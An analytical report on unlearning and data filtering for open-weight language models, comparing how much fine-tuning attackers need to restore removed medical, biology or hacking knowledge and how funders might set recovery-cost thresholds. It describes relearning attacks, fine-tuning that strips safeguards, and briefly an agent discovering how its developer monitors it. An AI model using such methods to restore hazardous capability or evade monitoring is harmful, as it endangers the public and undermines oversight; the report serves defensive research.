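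Because labelling tokens by hand would take far too long, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into features that people can describe. They found 600 medical features and marked the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with related neighbouring tokens. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels across the training data with little compute. It disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens.

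Masking and removal both use the classifier. With masking, the model processes the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it.

For the largest models, removing tokens gave an effective compute slowdown of about 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for filtering whole documents. Models trained with either filter scored near chance on two medical exams. When giving open-ended answers to common health questions, the token-filtered models were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One of them attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

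The next table shows how much fine-tuning on medical papers an attacker needed to bring each filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model level with an unfiltered one, and how much a model unlearned with RMU needed. The last column gives the ratio for RMU, using each filtered model in turn as the never-trained model.

| Filter | Tokens needed to recover, compared with RMU | Never-trained ratio for RMU |
|---|---|---|
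| Whole documents | 1.5 times | 0.67 |
| Tokens, masked | 3 times | 0.33 |
| Tokens, removed | 13 times | 0.08 |

A funder who used the document-filtered model as the standard would conclude that RMU had come two-thirds of the way to perfect removal, while one who used token removal would conclude that it had made very little progress. The never-trained ratio therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly the comparison model's developer cleaned its data, and a filter that misses material makes unlearning look better than it is.

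The document filter in this study let some medical text through. It discarded only 18% of documents, although the token classifier rated 37% as more than one-tenth medical. About half of the tokens it discarded were not medical. The *Deep Ignorance* filter was more aggressive for its subject, which may be why document filtering did so much better there. The two studies also differ in the unlearning method, the subject, the size of the models and the definition of recovery, so the figures of 1.5 and "more than ten" don't strictly contradict each other.

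A high error before an attack is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning the attack will take. Before the attack, RMU looked like the most effective of these methods, with an error in predicting medical text three times that of the model trained with token removal. But its error fell steeply within a few steps of fine-tuning, while the filtered models improved gradually.

The attacker in these experiments had an unlimited supply of free medical papers, so needing 13 times as many tokens mainly meant more computing. Good text on weapons is much scarcer. If an attacker runs out of it, the extra tokens could cost far more than 13 times as much, or the attack might fail. Repeating the same text might help, but the study doesn't show how much.

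A developer who wants a model to both lack certain knowledge and refuse questions about it would also do better filtering tokens than documents. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

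However, when Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text, but this made the models somewhat worse at everything. In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through training also made it about ten times less effective than using it from the start.

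### Larger models

As Rathi and Radford's models grew, the attacker needed a smaller share of the pretraining compute to restore the medical knowledge, with both filtering and RMU. The share fell faster for RMU. A falling share has two very different possible causes, so it does not necessarily mean that filtering is less effective on the largest models.

Rathi and Radford trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. As in the earlier calculation, the attacker's share is the attack tokens divided by the pretraining tokens.

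A model ten times as large is pretrained on ten times as many tokens. If the attacker needs as many tokens as before, those tokens' share of the pretraining total falls to a tenth of what it was. But each token takes ten times as much computing to process, so the attack needs ten times as much computing. The invented figures below show this case and another in which the larger model can also learn the material from less text.

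| Model size | Pretraining tokens | Attack tokens | Share of pretraining | Attack compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 400 million | 1% | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 20 billion | 400 billion | 400 million | 0.1% | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 20 billion | 400 billion | 40 million | 0.01% | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |

In the second row, the attacker's computing bill rises tenfold. In the third, it stays the same, but the attacker has to find only a tenth as much text. Finding text is probably the larger expense for weapons knowledge, so the third row would be worse for the defender than you would expect from the compute figure alone. A funder should therefore ask for the number of attack tokens at each model size as well as the share.

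Rathi and Radford warn that filtering might work less well on much larger models, because a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter or from a handful in its prompt. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. The leading open models are far larger. Maier puts Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, at 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models and 1,500 times as many as Rathi and Radford's largest model.

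### Skills, habits and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering seems to work best on precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* contrasts these with tendencies, such as producing toxic text or going along with harmful requests, which a model can display without special knowledge. The paper reports tests of two existing models with 1.7 billion parameters, one of them trained on data from which its developers had removed toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was considerably easier to mislead with a few examples of harmful answers in the prompt.

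Hacking falls between the two. It draws on facts about particular software flaws and on general skill at reading and writing code, which a model learns from ordinary programs. Filtering out texts about attacks removes the facts but leaves most of the skill.

Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this picture. In October 2026, amid growing fear of AI-driven cyberattacks, the company announced that it had reduced the model's hacking ability (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). It did so by removing cyberattack material from the training data before it released the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), compared with 33% for Kimi K3.

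The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro kept 48 of the 57.5 points by which the unreduced version had beaten K3. An attacker satisfied with an 81% success rate already has a far better hacking tool than Moonshot's previous model, and would face the recovery cost only to regain the lost 9.5 points.

Attackers may be able to regain even those points cheaply. Maier describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 built on the same base, with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If so, Moonshot probably removed the material only from this later training, and whatever K3 learned about hacking during pretraining is still in the weights. Rathi and Radford lost most of the benefit of filtering when they started 40% of the way through pretraining, and Moonshot would have started after pretraining ended.

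Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November, according to Maier. An outside team could then fine-tune the model on hacking tasks and measure what it costs to get back to 90.5%. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The result would be better evidence about limited filtering late in training than about models that never saw the material. Moonshot would have had to filter K3's pretraining data and retrain all 2.8 trillion parameters to produce such a model.

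## Cheaper ways to approach a never-trained model

Filtering the training data has given the most durable removal so far, but a developer who finds out after training that a model contains knowledge that should have been removed has to filter the data again and train a new model. A developer who wants one version for the public and another for approved virologists has to train twice. Filtering also requires labeling every document.

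Further research could reduce these costs by producing a model that resists relearning about as well as a never-trained one, without relabelling all the data or repeating the training run. Four methods published since 2025 partly achieve this, though mostly on small models or against weak attacks.

### Copying a never-trained model

The obvious shortcut is to train the existing model until it behaves like a never-trained one. Lee and colleagues tried this under ideal conditions, with a real never-trained model to copy. They used distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). At each position in a text, both models give a probability to every possible next token, and training minimises

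distillation loss = sum over possible next tokens of p × log(p ÷ q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The loss is zero when the two models agree exactly.

The team trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean as the forget domain, and a never-trained model of the same size on English alone. They then trained two students to copy the never-trained model's outputs on text in both languages. One student started as the model that knew Korean and the other from random weights. The loss fell close to zero for both. The team then attacked both students and the never-trained model with 500 steps of training on Korean, about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and kept the attacker's best result at each point.

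The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the never-trained model. The same pattern appeared in a 300-million-parameter model that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

Before the attack, the two students gave almost identical answers. They had the same architecture and teacher and differed only in their starting weights, so the student that had known Korean must have relearned it quickly because something survived in its weights. The capability remained even though the student imitated a never-trained model nearly perfectly, so poor imitation, which could explain a failure of ordinary unlearning, can't explain this one. A developer therefore can't establish that knowledge is gone by checking a model's answers, and probably can't remove it by training on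 answers alone.

### Adding noise before distillation

In practice, a developer doesn't have a never-trained model to copy, but can use an unlearned model as the teacher. Lee and colleagues unlearned models with three ordinary methods and distilled each one into a randomly initialized model. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The approach worked less well when the unlearning had gone badly. In the arithmetic test, RMU was supposed to preserve addition and subtraction but cut accuracy on them from 88% to 62%, and its student resisted relearning less than the others.

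Distilling into random weights cost about as much as training a new model. To reduce this, the team damaged the unlearned model instead of starting afresh, a method they call UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs). The developer unlearns the forget domain, adds noise to a copy of the result, and repairs the copy by distilling the undamaged unlearned model into it. The noise step is

noised weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

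where α sets how much of the old model to destroy and β scales the noise. If α is 0, nothing changes. If both are 1, the result is a random model. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, which the team used in its main comparisons, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a small random amount. In the scaling experiments, the repair continued until the copy regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain domain, or had gone through the pretraining data once.

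More noise slows relearning but lengthens the repair. In the language test, robustness rose roughly in line with the compute spent on repair. In the arithmetic test, α had to reach about 0.55 before robustness improved much. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

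The saving in compute is probably smaller than it sounds, because the team counted training steps and each distillation step also requires running the teacher. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running a teacher of the same size adds two. If the steps are otherwise the same size, 60% to 80% of the steps would use 80% to 107% of the compute. The saving in labels is more certain, and it matters more to a developer whose main difficulty is finding every hazardous document.

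### The test on Gemma-2-2B

Lee and colleagues ran one more realistic test, using WMDP and Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model with about 2 billion parameters. UNDO slowed relearning in biology and cybersecurity, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 points on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off between robustness and general knowledge.

The team blames too little repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion in the model's original pretraining, and this was enough to repair only light damage:

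| Noise (α) | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 (used in the test) | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% (chance) |

This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. In the small models, repairing the damage at α = 0.6 took 20% to 35% as much data as pretraining. For Gemma-2-2B, that would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. The team's runs took about 7 hours on one H200, so a full repair would take roughly 9,000 to 16,000 H200-hours. That would cost $64,000 to $112,000 at the November 2026 price. A research grant could cover that, and the result would show whether UNDO works on a real language model when the developer pays for the whole repair.

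### The dispute over UNDO

In an online forum discussion of the paper, one critic called the results underwhelming. The critic said one might have hoped for near-perfect robustness at 1% of the cost of training a new model, but UNDO needed about 30% of that cost to close half the robustness gap between ordinary unlearning and filtering. The team replied that developers previously had no way to make this trade-off, and that better distillation would probably lower the cost. Participants on both sides were surprised that full distillation had cost as much as pretraining. One had expected about a tenth, which would make UNDO far more attractive. The team suspected that it had tuned the distillation poorly or trained the original models too briefly.

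The critic also questioned why a developer would need unlearning. Roughly speaking, a model treated with RMU detects hazardous text and responds with noise, so distilling from it resembles filtering with a classifier. The developer could instead leave hazardous text out of the distillation data.

The team answered that a teacher can leak knowledge through its predictions on harmless text. Suppose the developer wants to remove the fact that a company has a data centre in a certain city, but the distillation data still contains a harmless sentence about its data centre in another city. When the teacher predicts the city's name there, it gives both cities a high probability, and the student learns about both. Applying unlearning to the teacher first should prevent this. In the team's preliminary experiments, filtering the distillation data worked for English and Korean but failed on children's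 stories, where the text to forget and the text to retain were much alike. Hazardous biology also looks a lot like ordinary biology, so filtering would probably fail there too.

The paper's lead author later became more pessimistic than the critic. In a personal post, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, he argues that robust unlearning after training is probably impossible with little compute. Each weight in a network supports many behaviours, so removing one capability means rebuilding structure that others share, and the compute needed grows with how much has to change. On this view, damaging the weights is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the capability is gone.

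The evidence for such a general claim is weak. The copying experiment shows that one very thorough way of changing a model's outputs fails in small models, and it doesn't test methods that target particular weights. The post's practical advice is easier to accept. Companies already distil large models into smaller ones to save money, and a company that applies unlearning to the large model first gets some of the protection for little extra cost. The post also recommends training models from the start so that developers can delete parts of their knowledge later.

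### Confining a domain to weights that can be deleted

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea of confining forget-domain knowledge to weights that can later be removed, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined it as selective gradient masking. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the forget domain before training begins. Text labelled as forget-domain updates only the reserved weights. Text labelled as retain-domain passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

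The main attraction is that the method tolerates missing labels. Once the labelled text has made the reserved weights specialise in the domain, unlabelled text on the same subject also relies on them, and so mostly updates them. Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge still escapes into the rest of the network:

leakage = forget-domain tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled forget-domain tokens

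In one experiment, a 64-million-parameter model was trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and Spanish was the knowledge to be removed. A fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage, which is the ratio of those two token counts, was therefore about 0.007. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 1. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but all of these models are tiny.

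The team then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, and fine-tuned it until it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model:

| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter removing biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter also removing medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

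If the model trained with the stricter filter stands in for the never-trained model, RMU has a never-trained ratio of 0.14 and masking has a ratio of 1. The attacker needed two-thirds as much data as the biology in the original training set, which was only about 137 million tokens. Some of the masked model's resistance may come from general damage, because it was also slightly worse at other subjects. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model that they had stopped training early, so that the two were equally good at other subjects. In that comparison, masking's advantage over the weaker filter disappeared in the later stages of the attack.

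Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They gave each of four domains, including virology and cybersecurity, its own small module that the developer can switch off. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same error on the removed domains, so a lower score means less knowledge. When half the training data had no labels, their method scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85, both before any attack.

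With full labels, the modular models resisted relearning about as well as filtered ones, and the attack seemed to recover less as the models grew. But the attack always used about 0.5 million tokens, while the training data grew with the model. Those tokens equaled about a fifth of the text the smallest model had seen on each domain, and about 0.2% for the largest. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this shrinking share would produce the trend. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a large model would withstand a serious attack.

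### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Masking and modules don't help with a model that already exists. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to move the knowledge after pretraining, in models with 26 to 35 billion parameters. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small subnetworks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

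REX first finds the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text uses much more than general text does. It copies them and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, and general text updates only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the copies. The developer then deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

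The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of harmless instructions, from which the team had removed life-science material.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
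| Fine-tuned with copies attached, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU alone, after fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8% figure for Qwen3.5, which is relevant to a developer who wants to fine-tune the model into an assistant before releasing it. During fine-tuning, the attached copies absorb much of the returning knowledge, and the developer then deletes them. An attacker who downloads the released model has no copies to attach, so the 63.0% figure is a better guide to what relearning can do.

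For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, harmless fine-tuning brought the score back almost exactly to its level before RMU. It seems that RMU only suppressed knowledge, while deleting the copies removed something that did not return. The lasting loss was about a third of the original models' accuracy above chance. It also depended on which experts were chosen, since deleting the same number of random experts from Intern-S2 barely changed the score.

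This is some evidence that knowledge can be removed after training with little compute, but it is weak because nobody attacked the models with hazardous text. The harmless fine-tuning also used fairly little compute. Qwen3.5 uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so fine-tuning it on 250 million tokens takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, a third as many as the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance*.

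### What removal costs the developer

| Method | Developer's cost | Labels needed | Largest model tested | Largest attack tested | Loss of useful ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNDO | 60–80% of the steps of a new training run, to match filtering | 0.01% of the data | 2 billion parameters (with light noise) | 8 million tokens on a small model; 500 steps on the largest | 4.88 MMLU points |
| Selective gradient masking | 5–6% more compute on Wikipedia; about 20% on the bilingual stories | Most of the forget domain and some other text | 254 million | 92 million forget-domain tokens | Slightly worse on other subjects unless the developer pays for the extra compute |
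| Separate modules | About one ordinary training run | All the data, though half the labels can be missing | 5 billion | 0.5 million tokens | Equivalent to about 4% of training compute with half the labels missing |
| Removable experts | About 270 million tokens of training for biology, plus RMU | A collection of forget-domain text | 35 billion | 250 million harmless tokens | 4.0–5.6 MMLU points for biology; 0.9–2.4 for cybersecurity |

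For a model that cost $100 million to train, masking would add $5 million to $6 million at the Wikipedia rate. Matching a filter with UNDO would cost $60 million to $80 million, based on the team's own step count. REX would cost almost nothing by comparison. Masking and modules require the developer to choose the domains before training, whereas the developer can use UNDO and REX to address a danger discovered later.

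Roland and colleagues report that their modules are five times cheaper than filtering, but this assumes that the developer wants five versions of the model. A developer releasing a single open-weight model needs only one filtered training run, so the main benefit of the modules in that case is that they tolerate missing labels.

General test scores also don't show which users are most affected. When REX removes hazardous biology, 57% to 75% of the points lost on MMLU come from ten biology and health subjects that make up only 15% of the questions. Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4 lowered its score on a test of school mathematics by 18 points, although fine-tuning restored most of the loss.

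## Setting the threshold for funding

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much recovery must cost an attacker before research on removal should be funded. The closest guidance is for developers deciding whether to release a model, and it has no figure either. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, note that no one has yet set risk thresholds for such models. They argue that open models need a wider margin of safety than closed ones, because a developer who releases the weights gives up most other protections.

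A funder could choose between four rules:

| Rule | Recovery should cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Budget rule | More than the attackers of concern can spend | Would the price stop them? |
| Scratch rule | About as much as training a new model | Do the weights help an attacker at all? |
| Never-trained rule | As much as teaching a model that never saw the material | Has the knowledge gone? |
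| Other-route rule | More than the attacker's cheapest alternative | Would an attacker still bother with this model? |

### The attacker's budget

The main advantage of the budget rule is that it compares the recovery cost with what attackers can spend. If removal puts recovery beyond the budget of everyone the funder worries about, the cost relative to a pretraining run doesn't matter. The rule also requires the funder to specify the attacker, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, machine learning expertise, good software for reinforcement learning and the ability to collect specialist data. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company then checked whether fine-tuning with its own training methods could raise the model to OpenAI's "High" level of biological or cyber capability.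 An internal advisory group concluded that it could not. This test reverses the budget rule, because it fixes the attacker's resources and measures the resulting capability.

A funder can set thresholds for more than one kind of attacker. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* matches five levels of security for AI companies' research secrets to five levels of attacker capacity, so a company can look up the security it needs against a given attacker. A similar scale for removal could set separate recovery costs for hobbyists, funded groups and large organisations.

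The threshold is hard to set because nobody knows how much these attackers can spend. A forum post, *The inevitable emergence of black market LLM infrastructure*, quotes the researcher Rishi Bommasani as saying that the study of such adversaries is still in its infancy compared with other areas of national security. Bommasani suggests that states may not be the main concern, since they could build their own models, and that the most obvious concern is a lone attacker with few resources. The post considers attackers in between more worrying, because they have plenty of technical skill, though less computing power than a state. The threshold could be a few thousand dollars or several million, depending on which of these attackers matters most.

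Attackers need expertise as well as money. Wallace and colleagues think a novice would lack the expertise to build some of the datasets in their simulated attack. A novice with $100,000 might therefore fail at an attack that a trained virologist could carry out with $1,000.

### The cost of a new model

A funder who sees the scratch rule satisfied needs to know nothing about attackers, because the release gave them nothing. *Self-Destructing Models*, which proposed this standard, defined it in two ways. When examples of the harmful task are scarce, the measure is

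data advantage = best score from the released model after n examples − best score from random weights after the same n examples

When examples are plentiful, it is

compute advantage = compute to reach a given score from random weights − compute to reach it from the released model

Ideally, both would be zero or less. The paper tested only the data advantage, on a tiny language model meant to predict people's professions from their biographies without being able to predict their gender. Simulated attackers had 50 attempts to optimize their fine-tuning and did hardly any better with the protected model than with random weights.

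*SOPHON* (2024) reports an apparently stronger result for classifiers. In one test, after 20 passes over the restricted data, the protected model's accuracy was 1.0%, compared with 39.7% for a model trained from scratch. But an attacker can always discard the weights and train from scratch, so this result, like a never-trained ratio above 1, is mostly evidence that the attack was weak. *Self-Destructing Models* points out that an attacker might also reset just part of the network, which would lose only some of the benefit of pretraining.

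The argument against the scratch rule is that a useful language model will almost never satisfy it. Suppose a new method raised the recovery cost of a $1 billion model from $2 to $1 million. The scratch ratio would be 0.001, so a funder who required a ratio near 1 would reject the method, even though it would be one of the best results the field could hope for.

### The cost of teaching a never-trained model

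The never-trained ratio measures progress in removal itself, so the never-trained rule suits a funder who is choosing between research projects.

At least one funder, the large American grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), already uses a version of this test. Its 2025 guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP*, accepts only methods that the researchers evaluate against an attacker who has the model's weights but not the removed information. The guide recommends Deeb and Roger's test, in which the attacker trains the model on some of the removed facts and tries to restore the rest.

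The guide defends this standard as suited to the theft of a model's weights. It is less suited to an attacker who has a collection of virology papers, a case the standard deliberately excludes. Such an attacker might still retrain the model cheaply, so a funder can use the standard to judge whether the research worked, but not whether it was worth doing.

### The cheapest other route

The other-route rule comes closest to measuring what removal would change in the world. *Self-Destructing Models* applied the same reasoning to access restrictions, which malicious users can get around if even one equally capable model is openly available. OpenAI applied it to release when it compared gpt-oss with rival open models. Wallace and colleagues write that the company gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it would have so few ways to intervene afterwards.

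Taken alone, however, the rule is easiest to pass when the attacker's alternative is cheap, which is when a defence does the least good. If a rival open model offers the same knowledge for $300, a defence with a recovery cost of $400 passes, but the attacker can still get the knowledge for $300. If the best alternative costs $1 million, a defence with a recovery cost of $500,000 fails, although it would stop far more people.

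The budget rule needs the alternative too, since an attacker who can't afford recovery may be able to afford something else. Putting them together gives a better test:

removal stops an attacker if their budget is below the lower of (recovery cost, cost of the cheapest other route)

This also shows when to stop funding stronger defences. Once recovery costs an attacker more than the alternative, raising that cost further achieves nothing until the alternative becomes more expensive too.

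### What a grant is worth

Even a method that passes this test may not deserve funding, because the research might fail, the removal has costs, and the money could do something else. For a single grant,

expected value = chance that the research succeeds × misuse prevented if it does − expected loss to legitimate users

Success here includes developers adopting the method, and users lose something only if developers adopt it. The funder then divides the expected value by the size of the grant and compares the result with the return on the next best use of the money.

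The following figures are invented, but they show how the threshold enters the calculation. Suppose there are 1,000 would-be attackers, with these budgets:

| Attackers | Budget of each | Stopped by a recovery cost of $10,000? | Stopped by $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | $1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 90 | $100,000 | No | Yes |
| 10 | $10 million | No | No |

Suppose a removal method with a recovery cost of $10,000 stops 900 attackers, and one with a recovery cost of $1 million stops 990. Suppose also that each attacker who gets the knowledge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 billion of damage, so stopping one is worth $100,000 on average. If developers adopt either method, biologists and other legitimate users lose $20 million worth of help.

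Two teams each ask for $600,000. One has a 5% chance of raising the recovery cost to $10,000, and the other has a 2% chance of raising it to $1 million.

$10,000 target: 5% × ($90 million − $20 million) = $3.5 million

$1 million target: 2% × ($99 million − $20 million) = $1.58 million

The easier target returns about $5.80 per grant dollar and the harder one about $2.60. If the next best use of the money returns $4 per dollar, the funder should support only the easier project.

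If attackers could get the same knowledge elsewhere for $50,000, the harder target would stop only the same 900 attackers as the easier one. The count also weights all attackers equally, regardless of how dangerous they are. The ten with $10 million probably have better laboratories and more staff than the other 990, and neither target stops them.

The costs measured so far fall well below both targets. Reversing unlearning takes a dollar or two of computing. Restoring the knowledge to a filtered model took about $3 of computing by one measure and more than $234 by another, so computing costs alone don't yet show that removal would stop any of the 1,000. If collecting the training data costs tens of thousands of dollars, as *Deep Ignorance* suggests, filtering might already stop 900. Computing would also cost more for larger models. The $234 attack would cost roughly $94,000 on a model 400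 times as large if every parameter were active for every token, but large models often use only a fraction of their parameters for each token and may need less text to learn the material.

The formula leaves out the risk, raised in *Self-Destructing Models*, that people may trust such defences too much. If a grant had a 1% chance of persuading a developer to release a model it should have withheld, and the release led to $100 million of extra misuse, the grant's expected value would fall by $1 million, which is well over half the value of the harder project.

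### One published copy

One attacker could pay to recover the knowledge and then publish the result, and everyone else could get the knowledge by downloading it. The discussion so far has assumed that each attacker pays for recovery separately.

Suppose that each attacker who can afford recovery has a 1% chance of sharing the recovered model, independently of the others. If anyone shares it, the defence stops nobody. The expected number stopped is then

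number priced out × (chance that no one shares) = number priced out × 0.99^(number who can pay)

At a recovery cost of $10,000, 100 attackers can pay:

900 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 900 × 0.366 ≈ 330

At $1 million, only ten can:

990 × 0.99¹⁰ = 990 × 0.904 ≈ 895

The higher cost stops 10% more attackers than the lower one without sharing, and 2.7 times as many with sharing. The main benefit of pricing out the 90 attackers with $100,000 is that none of them can supply the model to the other 900. This is worth much more than stopping those 90 from using it themselves.

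The effect is sensitive to the chance of sharing:

| Chance that each attacker shares | Stopped at $10,000 | Stopped at $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 990 |
| 0.1% | 814 | 980 |
| 1% | 330 | 895 |
| 5% | 5 | 593 |

Sharing also reverses the choice between the two grants. At 1%, the easier project's expected value falls from $3.5 million to $650,000, while the harder project's falls only from $1.58 million to $1.39 million. The harder project is worth about twice as much, although it is less than half as likely to succeed. If the next best use of the money returns $4 per dollar, neither project beats it.

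Several authors make the first half of this argument. Tse and colleagues write that one instance of malicious fine-tuning can give many users access to a compromised model. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* warns that copies of an open model spread quickly, and that changing its behaviour takes little expertise or money. None of them seems to have considered what copying implies for the recovery cost a defence should aim for.

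There is good evidence that people share altered models. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. They also note that altered image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. But removing refusals is cheap, so these cases are weak evidence of what someone would do after spending $1 million. An attacker who paid that much might well keep the model secret, to avoid attention or to sell access to it. If so, the chance of sharing falls as the recovery cost rises, which makes high thresholds look even better than in the table.

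The people who publish a recovered model may not be attackers. Wallace and colleagues note that fine-tuning for general science or defensive security can produce dangerous capabilities as a by-product. A university might restore a model's virology knowledge to help vaccine researchers and post the weights for colleagues. Suppose 100 such institutions could pay $1 million and each had the same 1% chance of sharing. The expected number of attackers stopped would drop from 895 to about 330, no better than the $10,000 defence in the original example. A funder therefore has to count everyone who might rebuild the knowledge, including people with legitimate reasons.

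Websites that host models could take down recovered versions. Casper and colleagues accept that this can make a model much harder to get, although existing copies would keep circulating. For the largest models, attackers also need a lot of computing power just to run a copy. Tse and colleagues think this concentrates the misuse of frontier open models among well-resourced attackers. A shared copy of such a model would therefore help the poorest attackers less than the calculation assumes.

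Attackers can share training data as well as models, and sharing data may matter more. A recovered model goes out of date when a better one appears, but a good dataset works on the new model too. If collecting the data costs $50,000 and running the attack costs $200, the first attacker pays $50,200. Anyone who then obtains the dataset pays only $200 for each model, including later ones with the same knowledge removed. A defence that relies on scarce data is therefore more fragile than one that relies on expensive computing, which attackers must repeat for each new model. This is a reason to discount the large data costs that make filtering look strong today.

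### Benefits that don't depend on determined attackers

Most people who fine-tune open models want something harmless, such as a customer-service assistant or better performance in their own language, but they can still damage the models' safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened models' safety training.

Suppose a school fine-tunes an open model into a science tutor and unknowingly weakens its refusals. A pupil who asks the tutor about nerve agents has only a chat window and can't retrain the model. If the hazardous knowledge is still missing after the school's fine-tuning, the tutor can provide little dangerous information. The threshold is much lower here, since removal has to survive only the training that honest users carry out. Filtering survived such training in *Deep Ignorance*, where fine-tuning on Wikipedia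 restored none of the missing knowledge, but most of the unlearning methods that researchers have tested this way failed.

Tse and colleagues add that when many products share one base model, a flaw in that model affects all of them, and the developer can't make anyone install a correction. By the same reasoning, a lasting safeguard in the base model protects every product built on it. The harm prevented per user is probably small, because few pupils are serious threats. But the benefit doesn't disappear when one person publishes a recovered model, and the research is much more likely to succeed.

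Siddiqui and colleagues argue more generally that imperfect control of capabilities can still do a lot of good if developers combine several kinds of control. Combining them works well for a company that runs its own model behind filters and monitoring, but less well for open weights, because an attacker can remove the filters and monitoring.

The other benefit concerns a model that might itself misbehave. Open Philanthropy's guide suggests removing what AI agents know about how companies monitor them. This benefit depends on whether the model could find the information or work it out during a task without anyone noticing. An agent with a web browser might need only seconds to find a published paper, so the developer would also have to restrict its access or watch its searches. The GPU-hours needed to recover the knowledge hardly matter here unless the model can start its own training runs.

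Removing this kind of knowledge would do very little harm to legitimate users, because hardly anyone except safety researchers needs a model with knowledge of how its developer monitors it. A project to remove it could therefore be worth funding even if it prevented only a small amount of misuse. In its 2025 review of technical AI safety, Arb Research mentions the more ambitious idea of unlearning tendencies such as deception and power-seeking. That looks much less promising, because filtering has worked poorly on general tendencies compared with precise facts.

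### Who pays for the research, and why

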